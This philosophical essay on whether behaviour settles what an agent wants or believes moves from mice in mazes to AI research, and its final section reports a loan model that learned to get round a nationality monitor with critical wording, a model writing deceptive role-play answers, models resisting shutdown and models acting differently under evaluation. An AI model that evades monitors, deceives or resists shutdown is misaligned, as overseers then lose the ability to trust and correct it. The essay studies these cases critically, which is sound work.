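So far, the researcher has taken for granted what the mouse believes about the maze. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute beliefs and a goal to a system together. They specify an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. This description fits if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance, in that environment, of succeeding at least once. The real environment doesn't affect whether the description fits, so a mouse that goes to the cheese might be looking for water because it believes that water smells of cheese.

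They prove that every system fits some description of this kind, though it may be a trivial one. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, nothing the system does affects its chances, so all behaviour is equally good, including a stone's. The existence of such a description is therefore no evidence that a system has a goal.

In their other main result, McGregor and his co-authors prove that a system is deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in what it does, if and only if there is a description on which its behaviour is the *only* best behaviour. Someone who knew that description could work out exactly what the system would do. But according to the formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, there are generally many such descriptions for the same behaviour, so knowing what the system does isn't enough to work out which one is right.

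A mouse will run through the maze only once and is certain to turn left. It may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left. Or it may want something else and believe that turning right would make success impossible. Turning left is the single best behaviour under either description. The proof works because we can construct a description like the second for any deterministic system, but we learn nothing useful about the mouse from it.

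If the 80% mouse is truly random, no description makes its behaviour the single best option. Its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture gives it the best possible chance of success, so does each policy in the mixture. Limits on memory can change this. For example, a driver might have to take the second of two identical exits without being able to remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she takes the right one a quarter of the time, and no other rule that works without memory does as well. So random behaviour could be the single best policy for a forgetful mouse.

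McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which descriptions are better than others. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and computation.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

We might be able to predict what an agent will do even if we can't settle what it wants or believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out the extent to which past behaviour makes this possible. They assume that an AI system chooses whatever is best according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the setting where researchers observed it.

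In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. At a certain level of blood pressure, every patient does well on A and half do well on B, but only 40% of patients are at that level. Suppose all patients start taking another drug that brings them to it. The AI's choice then depends on what it believes would happen to the other 60%, whom nobody has observed at that level. Bellot and his co-authors construct two models that fit all the observations. In the first, A would work for 80% of all patients and B for 20%. In the second, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The AI could have either model, and would choose A with the first and B with the second.

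We can still put limits on how much better the AI thinks A is. The 40% of patients whom researchers have observed at that level contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to A's advantage. The other 60% could raise or lower this by up to 0.6. The AI must therefore put A's overall advantage between −0.4 and 0.8, so it could choose either treatment. If 90% of patients had been at that level to begin with and the success rates were the same, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and we could predict that the AI would choose A.

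Bellot and colleagues give exact conditions for ruling out at least one of an AI's possible choices when researchers set some feature of the environment to a known value. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible choices. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

These bounds also assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. Suppose instead that the AI has learned to pursue a substitute for the patients' health. If the substitute counts at least 90% of healthy outcomes as good, the lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to health, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour is no help. So the bounds are useful once we have a fairly good idea of an agent's goal, but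 we can't use them to find out whether the mouse likes cheese.

They say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, according to its own model, changing a person's race or gender would not change the expected outcome of its decision. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention, so nobody could show from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair. This is a thin sense of "intends", because it depends only on what the AI believes and not on what it aims to do.

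### Narrowing the candidates

Many rival explanations of the mouse's behaviour are easy to rule out. If the mouse might just be in the habit of turning left, the researcher can move the cheese to the right and see which way it turns. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may want only to reach *x*, or it may also like a square *y* that it passes on the way. The researcher can move the walls to find out whether it goes to *y* for its own sake, and how much further away *x* has to be before it settles for *y*.

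In a simulation of 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 on average, which is why Amin and Singh recommend using several mazes.

A researcher who could rearrange the maze freely could measure a rational agent's utility function as precisely as she liked. She would first find the best and worst outcomes, perhaps the cheese and the empty arm, and then offer gambles between them. If the mouse would give up a guaranteed crumb of bread for a 60% chance of cheese but not for a 50% chance, the crumb is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where the empty arm is 0 and the cheese is 1. Only the zero point and unit of the scale would remain open. Utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, just as Celsius and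 Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperatures.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for a kind of noisily rational agent: its behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines its utility function, up to a constant added to every value. But a researcher may not need the agent's exact utility function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing an agent in suitably varied environments can be enough to find a utility function that carries over to new ones.

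All of these results depend on assumptions about how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think no such assumption will ever be exactly right for people. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that other patterns fit better. They cite experiments in which wrong assumptions led to large errors about what people want, though better assumptions reduced the errors. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual proofs fail if an agent changes its behaviour when it is being evaluated. For example, if a mouse went to the cheese only while the researcher was watching, testing it in more mazes would not reveal this.

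We can also ask people what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it is much easier to say that you would like coffee at eight every morning than to show it by making coffee at eight for several days. But what people say is also part of their policy. A perverse Ada might want to stay in her job and reliably say and do the opposite of what would serve that wish. Her friend is right to dismiss this account, but doing so assumes that people usually mean what they say.

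### From many candidates to no fact

Amin and Singh, and Armstrong and Mindermann, assume that the agent has a true utility function and ask whether an observer could find it, so their results are about underdetermination. None of these theorems rules out a fact about what the mouse wants.

There can be a definite fact about whether an agent has a goal even when its behaviour doesn't settle the question. Suppose an engineer builds two robot mice that behave identically in every maze. One works out where the cheese is and heads for it, but has an unreliable motor. The other looks up each move in an enormous table and never represents cheese. Someone who only watched the robots couldn't tell them apart, but the engineer could, and many people would say that only the first has the goal of getting cheese.

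We could conclude that there is no fact about what the mouse wants only if we added that nothing except its policy bears on the question. Dennett comes close to accepting this, but he judges accounts by how well they predict, so he wouldn't accept every account that fits the behaviour. To predict what the perverse mouse will do, we have to work out what a clumsy cheese-lover would do and then describe it as a failure to avoid cheese. The extra step doesn't improve the prediction, so the two accounts aren't tied for best. Even on Dennett's view, then, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't show that the mouse's goal is indeterminate.

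A better candidate for indeterminacy is a robot whose inner workings are as ambiguous as its behaviour. Suppose its program gives cheese the lowest possible score, but its motors are wired to move it towards low scores. If the engineer meant it to avoid cheese and wired the motors backwards by mistake, we might say that it is trying to avoid cheese and failing. If she reversed both on purpose, the reversals cancel out, and it is an ordinary cheese-seeking robot with an unusual scoring system. But if nobody designed it, and both reversals arose together by trial and error, little except the low score supports saying that it is trying to avoid cheese. Someone who knew exactly how this robot was wired could still wonder whether "it dislikes cheese" could be true or false of it.

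## Degrees of fit between behaviour and a goal

Many rival goals fit the behaviour of a mouse that goes to the cheese in 80% of trials. Researchers can also measure how closely that behaviour fits a single goal, such as getting the cheese. The available measures give scores that rise gradually, much as a person can match a dispositional stereotype more or less closely. This raises the question of whether the mouse starts to pursue the cheese at any particular score.

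### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two forecasts. One gives every available action the same probability. The other assumes that the system works towards the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. We can choose whichever level of skill makes the second forecast most accurate. MEG is the average amount by which the second forecast then beats the first:

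MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( ln π<sup>maxent</sup>(D) − ln(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

U is the utility function for the goal, and π is the system's actual policy. For each decision D, π<sup>maxent</sup>(D) is the probability the second forecast assigns to the action the system takes, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of actions available. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the system does, and the maximum is over levels of skill.

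The mouse makes one decision between two arms of the maze. The best version of the second forecast gives a probability of 0.8 to the arm with the cheese. It scores ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 when the mouse goes to the cheese and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 when it doesn't, which averages −0.50. The first forecast always scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference is 0.19. For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability *p*, MEG is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2, which gives these values:

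| Chance of going to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

These numbers don't determine where pursuing a goal begins. We could pick a cut-off, such as 0.1, but it wouldn't work for other tasks, because the score grows with the number of decisions. Over ten trials, the 80% mouse scores 1.9 in total, nearly three times what a perfect cheese-seeker scores in one trial.

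MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is directed at the goal rather than random. If a mouse goes to the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, that result is about 47 times as likely from a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time as from one that wanders at random. If another mouse goes to the cheese in 120 trials out of 200, that result is about 56 times as likely from a mouse that goes there 60% of the time as from a random one. Enough trials can therefore make us fairly sure that the second mouse isn't just wandering, but more trials wouldn't settle whether to say that it is pursuing the cheese.

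A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19. This is deliberate, because MEG measures how unlikely the results are to be an accident, and steady avoidance isn't an accident either. MacDermott and his co-authors mention that we could instead give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. The 20% mouse would then score −0.19 for getting the cheese. But this assumes that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said we can't get from observation.

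The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so we have to leave its own actions out of the outcomes. Even then, the goal with the highest score may not be the one we expect. In one experiment, the researchers widened a target in a grid from one square to as many as four, and each time calculated the best policy for reaching it. As the target grew, the policy's score for reaching it fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the policy still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest target squares.

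They also prove that if a mouse can affect whether it eats only by affecting where it ends up, it scores at least as high for ending up in certain places as for eating. A high score therefore doesn't show that the mouse wants something for its own sake.

### Performance and ability

An 80% mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may smell the cheese perfectly well and not always bother. MEG is the same in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing an agent's performance with what its capabilities allow:

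goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the agent's capabilities − random performance)

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and its nose is right only 80% of the time, the mouse is doing as well as it can and scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is never wrong, the same behaviour scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A mouse with a perfect nose that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time scores −0.6, so this measure also distinguishes avoidance from pursuit.

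Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements contained random errors. To assess a model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it always estimated heights that accurately. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's ability would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm, the model scores 0.5.

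Most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, said it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Neither built perfect towers in a harder task, where the environment sometimes replaced a model's action with a random one, but both scored very highly because they did about as well as they could.

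The models ranked similarly across four tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how likely they were to rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, though not to the level its capabilities allowed.

This method assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. A model that was equally half-hearted about everything would seem to have poor abilities and full commitment. The method also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and his co-authors point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early could be half-heartedly pursuing a tall tower, or wholeheartedly pursuing a reasonably tall tower built with few measurements. If we subtracted a small penalty for each measurement from its performance, the same behaviour might score 1.

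### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through mazes drawn in text. They prompted the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time.

In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. The researchers removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal on average. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal square, and one of them had a useless key on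 it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. We would expect about half if neither the key nor anything else made it prefer one path.

The figure of 75% is less striking than it sounds because it describes only about 3% of the model's moves. Some of those moves would have gone towards the key by chance. If the key is behind the model, for example, any step backwards counts as a step towards it.

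Arghal and colleagues also looked for traces of goals inside the model, using *probes*. A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact, such as where the goal square is, from the model's internal activity. They ran the probes on mazes with no keys. The best type of probe correctly identified what a square contained (the model, the goal, a wall or nothing) about 70% of the time. Its best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

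The researchers used the probe's output as a map of what the model "believed" about the maze. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to this map, and an average of 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been right if the map had been correct. So some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from a mistaken picture of the maze. But the probe makes its own errors, and in most conditions the real maze accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the map did.

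Another probe was used to look for plans in the model's activity. Just before the model answered, this probe could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe for the next five moves, using activity from before the model had started to reason, got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This suggests that the model had a rough plan of where it was going.

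To test whether such activity guides the model's choices, the researchers copied activity from a run on one maze into a run on another with a different goal location or starting point. In 456 attempts, copying it into any single layer they tested never changed the move, but copying it into all the layers at once did. The information seems to be spread across the model, and being able to read it in one place with a probe does not show that the model uses it there.

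### Was the key a goal?

We can't tell from the probes whether the model was trying to get the key, because they covered only mazes without one. The prompt stated that keys open doors and stressed that the model must pick up the key first. In a maze without a door, the model may have followed this advice anyway, as a mistaken means of reaching the goal square. Arghal and his co-authors suspect instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Or perhaps getting the key was a further goal in some runs.

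The evidence can favour either pursuing or avoiding the key, depending on how we describe the runs. Suppose we treat each run in the mazes without a door as a single choice between taking the key and leaving it. The formula for the mouse then gives a score of 0.24 for *avoiding* the key, since the model left it in 83% of runs. If we look only at the non-optimal moves, and treat each as a choice between going towards the key and not, the same formula gives 0.13 for pursuing it. Both calculations are crude, because they assume that a system moving at random would be equally likely to take either option. The two results are compatible, because the model usually left the key but most of its non-optimal moves were towards it.

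Other AI systems have pursued keys much more persistently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it behaved as though its objective were to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but will make long detours to collect keys it can't use when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. The language model had only one useless key to collect, and usually didn't collect it.

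To find out whether an animal presses a lever out of habit or to get food, psychologists make the food worthless to it and see whether it keeps pressing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of this test, called *outcome devaluation*, for language-model agents. Researchers could tell GPT-OSS-20B that there is no door and that the key opens nothing. If it stopped making detours, it had probably been treating the key as a means of reaching the goal square. If it continued, they could put a wall in front of the key. An agent with the goal of getting the key should go round the wall, while a mere association might only move it a step or two towards the key. The same paper warns that behaviour in such simple tasks establishes little by itself, because a system can solve them in many ways.

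For now, the experiment doesn't settle whether the model had the goal of getting the key, though it gives good evidence for the weaker claim that keys influenced its moves. The prompt for each move showed the current maze and whether the model was carrying the key, but not its earlier moves. To pursue the key, the model would therefore have had to choose it afresh at every step. That doesn't rule out a goal, since the model pursued the goal square in the same way, but it makes the kind of lasting commitment that Bratman describes in people less plausible.

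### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than an underlying property of the system.

In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none. Everything it does is equally useless, so searching for cheese gets the same score as wandering about. This is a real limitation of MEG, which is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. But MacDermott and his co-authors say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean the goal is absent, and we could learn what this mouse is after by putting cheese in the maze.

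Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later? Would owning the legal rights to the cheese satisfy it?

Experiments could answer some of these questions, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or offering a choice between cheese now and cheese later. The question about legal rights probably has no answer, because nothing in the mouse's behaviour or brain bears on it. But this leaves the mouse's goal open only in the way Ada's intention left open whether a transfer to the sister company would count as leaving. It can still be definite that the mouse is after cheese and not water.

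Rajcic and Søgaard next argue that if two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. They acknowledge that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence that there is nothing to measure, though it may show that the model is inadequate. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes a related criticism of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who objected that biologists can't observe the internal programs that were supposed to make behaviour goal-directed. Okasha replies that what makes something goal-directed is a separate question from how we can tell.

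Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system may not reveal its goal, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. Since the researchers knew which task they had given each network, the result shows that one kind of probe couldn't identify the task from the weights, not that there was no fact about which task it was. Arghal et al. had more success with probes that read a network's activity while it was working, though on a different problem.

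Their position is stronger when they follow Dennett in allowing several equally good interpretations, though Dennett holds that how well each one predicts is an objective matter. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

### Facts relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument. They start from an existing definition, on which a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that we can't apply any of these four conditions without first making a choice. If a person feels their way with a stick, we have to decide whether the stick is part of the person.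 Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model of it.

We can say that a thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals as trivial, we need a standard for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. We also have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame*. They describe the choices as arbitrary and conclude that whether a system has agency always depends on the frame.

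There are still facts about agency. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both are facts. *Wigner's Frame* (2025) similarly argues that quantum states can be relative to a reference frame and still be "not subjective". Likewise, once we have chosen which outcomes and actions to consider, the 80% mouse has a MEG of 0.19 for getting the cheese, whoever calculates it.

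The comparison with speed is imperfect. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but no such rule converts "the thermostat has a goal" into "the thermostat has no goal". People also ask whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese without mentioning any standard. Their question may be incomplete, like asking how fast the passenger is moving without saying relative to what, or the context may usually make the standard clear.

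We can also have reasons for preferring one frame to another. Suppose that a mouse goes to the cheese in 60% of trials, and its MEG is only 0.02. A researcher then notices that the mouse always goes there when it hasn't been fed, which is one trial in five, and goes half the time otherwise (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). If the researcher includes hunger in the model and assumes that cheese matters to the mouse only when it is hungry, the MEG rises to 0.14. The increase comes from a change of frame, but the change isn't arbitrary, because hunger predicts what the mouse will do, and when hungry it clearly pursues the cheese.

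A working thermostat also differs from the stuck one on any sensible choice of frame, because it responds when the room cools. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes two features that philosophers have used to identify goal-directed systems. A *plastic* system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and a *persistent* one corrects for disturbances. A falcon hunting prey is both plastic and persistent.

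These features are harder to apply when a system fails. A cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Tugby doubts that anyone can define goals purely in terms of what a system would do, such as chase a mouse if one came out, because the definitions he considers either have counterexamples or become empty. He explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real disposition of the system, which its behaviour reveals but does not define. If he is right, there can be a fact about what the cat is waiting for even if no mouse appears.

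Plasticity, persistence and dispositions all come in degrees. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 60% of the time, and neither hunger nor anything else the researcher can measure or find in its brain makes a difference. It has only a slight, steady tendency to turn towards the cheese, which it quickly loses if anything gets in the way. By some reasonable standards it pursues the cheese feebly, and by others it doesn't pursue it at all. Supervaluationists would treat these standards as sharpenings of "pursue" and conclude that it is neither true nor false that the mouse pursues the cheese. The dependence on a standard leads to indeterminacy here because reasonable standards conflict and nothing about the mouse favours one of them. But all reasonable standards would count a mouse as pursuing the cheese if it goes there every time, finds a way round each new wall and stops when it is full.

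## Whether an AI system pursues an objective

Unlike a mouse running towards cheese, an AI system might be trying to mislead the researcher watching it. Developers would like to detect this. To check that a detector works, they need transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the right examples. They are concerned with *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a transcript shows this depends on what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the text may not be enough to determine either.

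### Reflex or plan

A stick insect deceives birds just by its shape. An opossum plays dead only when something threatens it, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, so her deception is strategic.

Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a dog whines at the door, then plays in the garden once it is let out. It may want its owner to falsely believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting from habit.

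*Indeterminate Intentions* raises the same question about a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The model summarises an application, and another copy of the model reads the summary and makes the decision. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that the model earned more reward for favouring certain nationalities. They also added a monitor that penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. After training, the model described applicants of the other nationalities more critically, which influenced the decisions without triggering the monitor.

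The model may have planned this, working out for each application that the monitor would object to a mention of nationality and choosing critical language to convey the same message. Or training may have left it with a habit of writing more critically about some nationalities, without any awareness of why. The summaries would be the same either way. Smith and colleagues guess that it is a habit, because the model learned in such a narrow environment, but think finding out would take further investigation.

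They generally advise changing the prompt and seeing how the behaviour changes. For example, we could tell the loan model that the monitor is off today. A model that was planning around the monitor might mention nationality openly, while a model acting out of habit should write the same summaries as before. But a planning model that didn't believe us would also write the same summaries, so to interpret the result we need to know what the model believes.

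On a theory like Millikan's, the critical language might have the *function* of getting past the monitor even if it is only a habit, because training preserved it for that effect. In the same sense, a stick insect's shape has the function of deceiving birds, though nobody thinks the insect intends to deceive them.

### Playing a part

To get examples of deception, researchers often give a model a part to play. One prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, casts the model as a secret agent who guards classified documents under the White House and is hiding a security incident. The President arrives and asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, in a passage that also described the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt. But actors who say false things on stage aren't lying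 to the audience, and Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they were likely to encounter such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the prompts implausible. When asked what job the prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested AI safety researcher. This is some evidence that Gemini treats the scenario as unreal, although, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the questions may have drawn attention to that possibility.

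A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then said it was Qwen. This would be a lie if Gemini still believed it was Gemini. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the characters from MASK. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief.

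One alternative is that Gemini was only following instructions. Smith and colleagues reply that telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. That helps their case but doesn't rule out the alternative, because an obedient system might treat "You are Qwen" as an identity to maintain and "Pretend you are Qwen" as a game that the user can end.

### Beliefs and goals both unknown

If we know what an agent wants, we can often infer its beliefs from what it does. This works fairly well for animals, because we can usually assume that they want things like food and safety. If a hungry dog digs under one bush and ignores another, it probably believes there is food under the first. Smith and colleagues point out that we have no comparable list of what language models want, if they want anything. We therefore have to infer the loan model's beliefs and goals together from its behaviour,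 which is the problem Davidson's interpreter had with beliefs and meanings.

It is also harder to tell when a chatbot says something it doesn't believe than when a person does. If Ada says there is no cake left and then goes to the cupboard for a slice, we trust her action over her words. But when a chatbot that only produces text contradicts itself, we have only its statements to compare, and it isn't obvious which expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore see promise in studying systems that can act, such as coding agents. If an agent reports that a file doesn't exist and then opens it, its action is evidence against its report.

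All this shows that transcripts are difficult to label, but Smith and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that there may sometimes be no "ground truth" about which belief a system has. They imagine someone who has left a keycard at home. We could describe this person as believing that it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Many such descriptions might predict the person's behaviour equally well, and there may be no deeper fact about which one is correct.

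The keycard example is convincing, but it concerns how precise a belief is. The person still definitely believes the keycard is at home and not at the office. Similarly, there may be no fact about exactly what the loan model represents about the monitor, even if the model definitely isn't planning around it. Smith and colleagues call the difficulties surmountable and expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI systems in principle, as it is in intelligent animals. They don't think deception in general lacks a ground truth, and they accept that some present cases are clear, such as when a model writes out its intention to deceive before it answers.

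### Testing rival explanations

Smith and colleagues recommend Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025) as an example of how to investigate a model's motives. Other researchers had found that some models got round a mechanism for shutting them down partway through a series of tasks. It looked as though the models wanted to keep running. Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its written reasoning, which was mostly about finishing the tasks. They suspected that the model had taken this to be more important than allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

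Bennett recommended this kind of test for the monkey's warning cry, because the two explanations predict different results. A model determined to keep running should have resisted the clearer instruction too. Gemini might still have had some weaker preference for staying on, which a clear instruction outweighed, and other models might respond differently. But the test shows that behaviour that seems to show a sinister goal can have an ordinary explanation, and that a small change to the prompt may be enough to reveal it.

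Such tests are less informative if a model suspects it is being tested, as Gemini may have with the prompts from MASK. The model may then behave well because it is generally disposed to, or only because it thinks someone may be checking. This makes its objectives harder to establish, but it is no reason to think that there is no fact about them.

### An object that nobody chose

In those cases there may well be a fact about the system's objective that researchers haven't found. A better candidate for a question with no answer comes from the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider what happens when the first player is a language model.

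The model replies that it has thought of something and answers each question consistently with its earlier answers. Eventually the player gives up, and the model names an object, say a teapot. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply, and when the player does this, the model may name a kettle instead. Both objects fit all the earlier answers. If the model had settled on a teapot at the start, it should have named a teapot each time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never settled on anything, and that each answer only narrowed the set of objects it could still name.

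Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this on several older models. They gave a model a list of ten numbers or other items and asked it to secretly choose one, then had it answer another player's questions. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the copy what it had chosen. Nearly every model changed its choice at least once in nearly every game. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its number in 43% of turns, although its answers to the other player never contradicted one another. Chance can't explain much of this, because the model was set to always pick the most probable next word. So at each point in the game, it was fairly definite what GPT-4o would say if asked for its number, but that number kept changing, so GPT-4o had hardly chosen one.

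An ordinary chatbot has nowhere to keep a secret between turns, because the program feeds the whole conversation back into the model each time and the model produces its next reply from that. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turn this into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose that in a game of hangman the letters so far are "_ouse" and the player guesses "m". The model should say yes if the secret word is "mouse" and no if it is "house". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so if the model has nothing else to go on, its answer can't depend on which word it chose earlier.

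The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always chose "house" could play honestly from the conversation alone, because its weights (the fixed numbers that training produces) would determine the word. That doesn't explain the behaviour of GPT-4o, which kept changing its number.

Baldelli and colleagues also stopped games of Hangman after four turns and continued each one in several copies. They asked one copy to reveal the word and asked the others about particular words that still fitted. Four open models stuck to a single word in only 2% to 12% of games. When the researchers gave them private notes to rewrite after every turn, this rose to between 76% and 100%. But when the models played a patient with a hidden illness, one was consistent in at most 20% of games even with notes.

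*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) shows that a player in a guessing game can't always tell whether the host has picked a number. In the game, the host picks a five-digit number and scores the player's guesses. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never picks a number but always gives a score that fits its earlier scores. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat this host, exactly as many as against an honest one. ChatGPT Voice, by contrast, contradicted itself in all five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played against it, though it claimed each time to have chosen a number.

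So the question "Which object was the model thinking of?" has no answer, and more evidence would not supply one, because nothing in the weights or the conversation picks out the teapot rather than the kettle. It is false, rather than borderline, that the model had chosen an object, just as it is false that Ada intends to leave in June if she has no month in mind.

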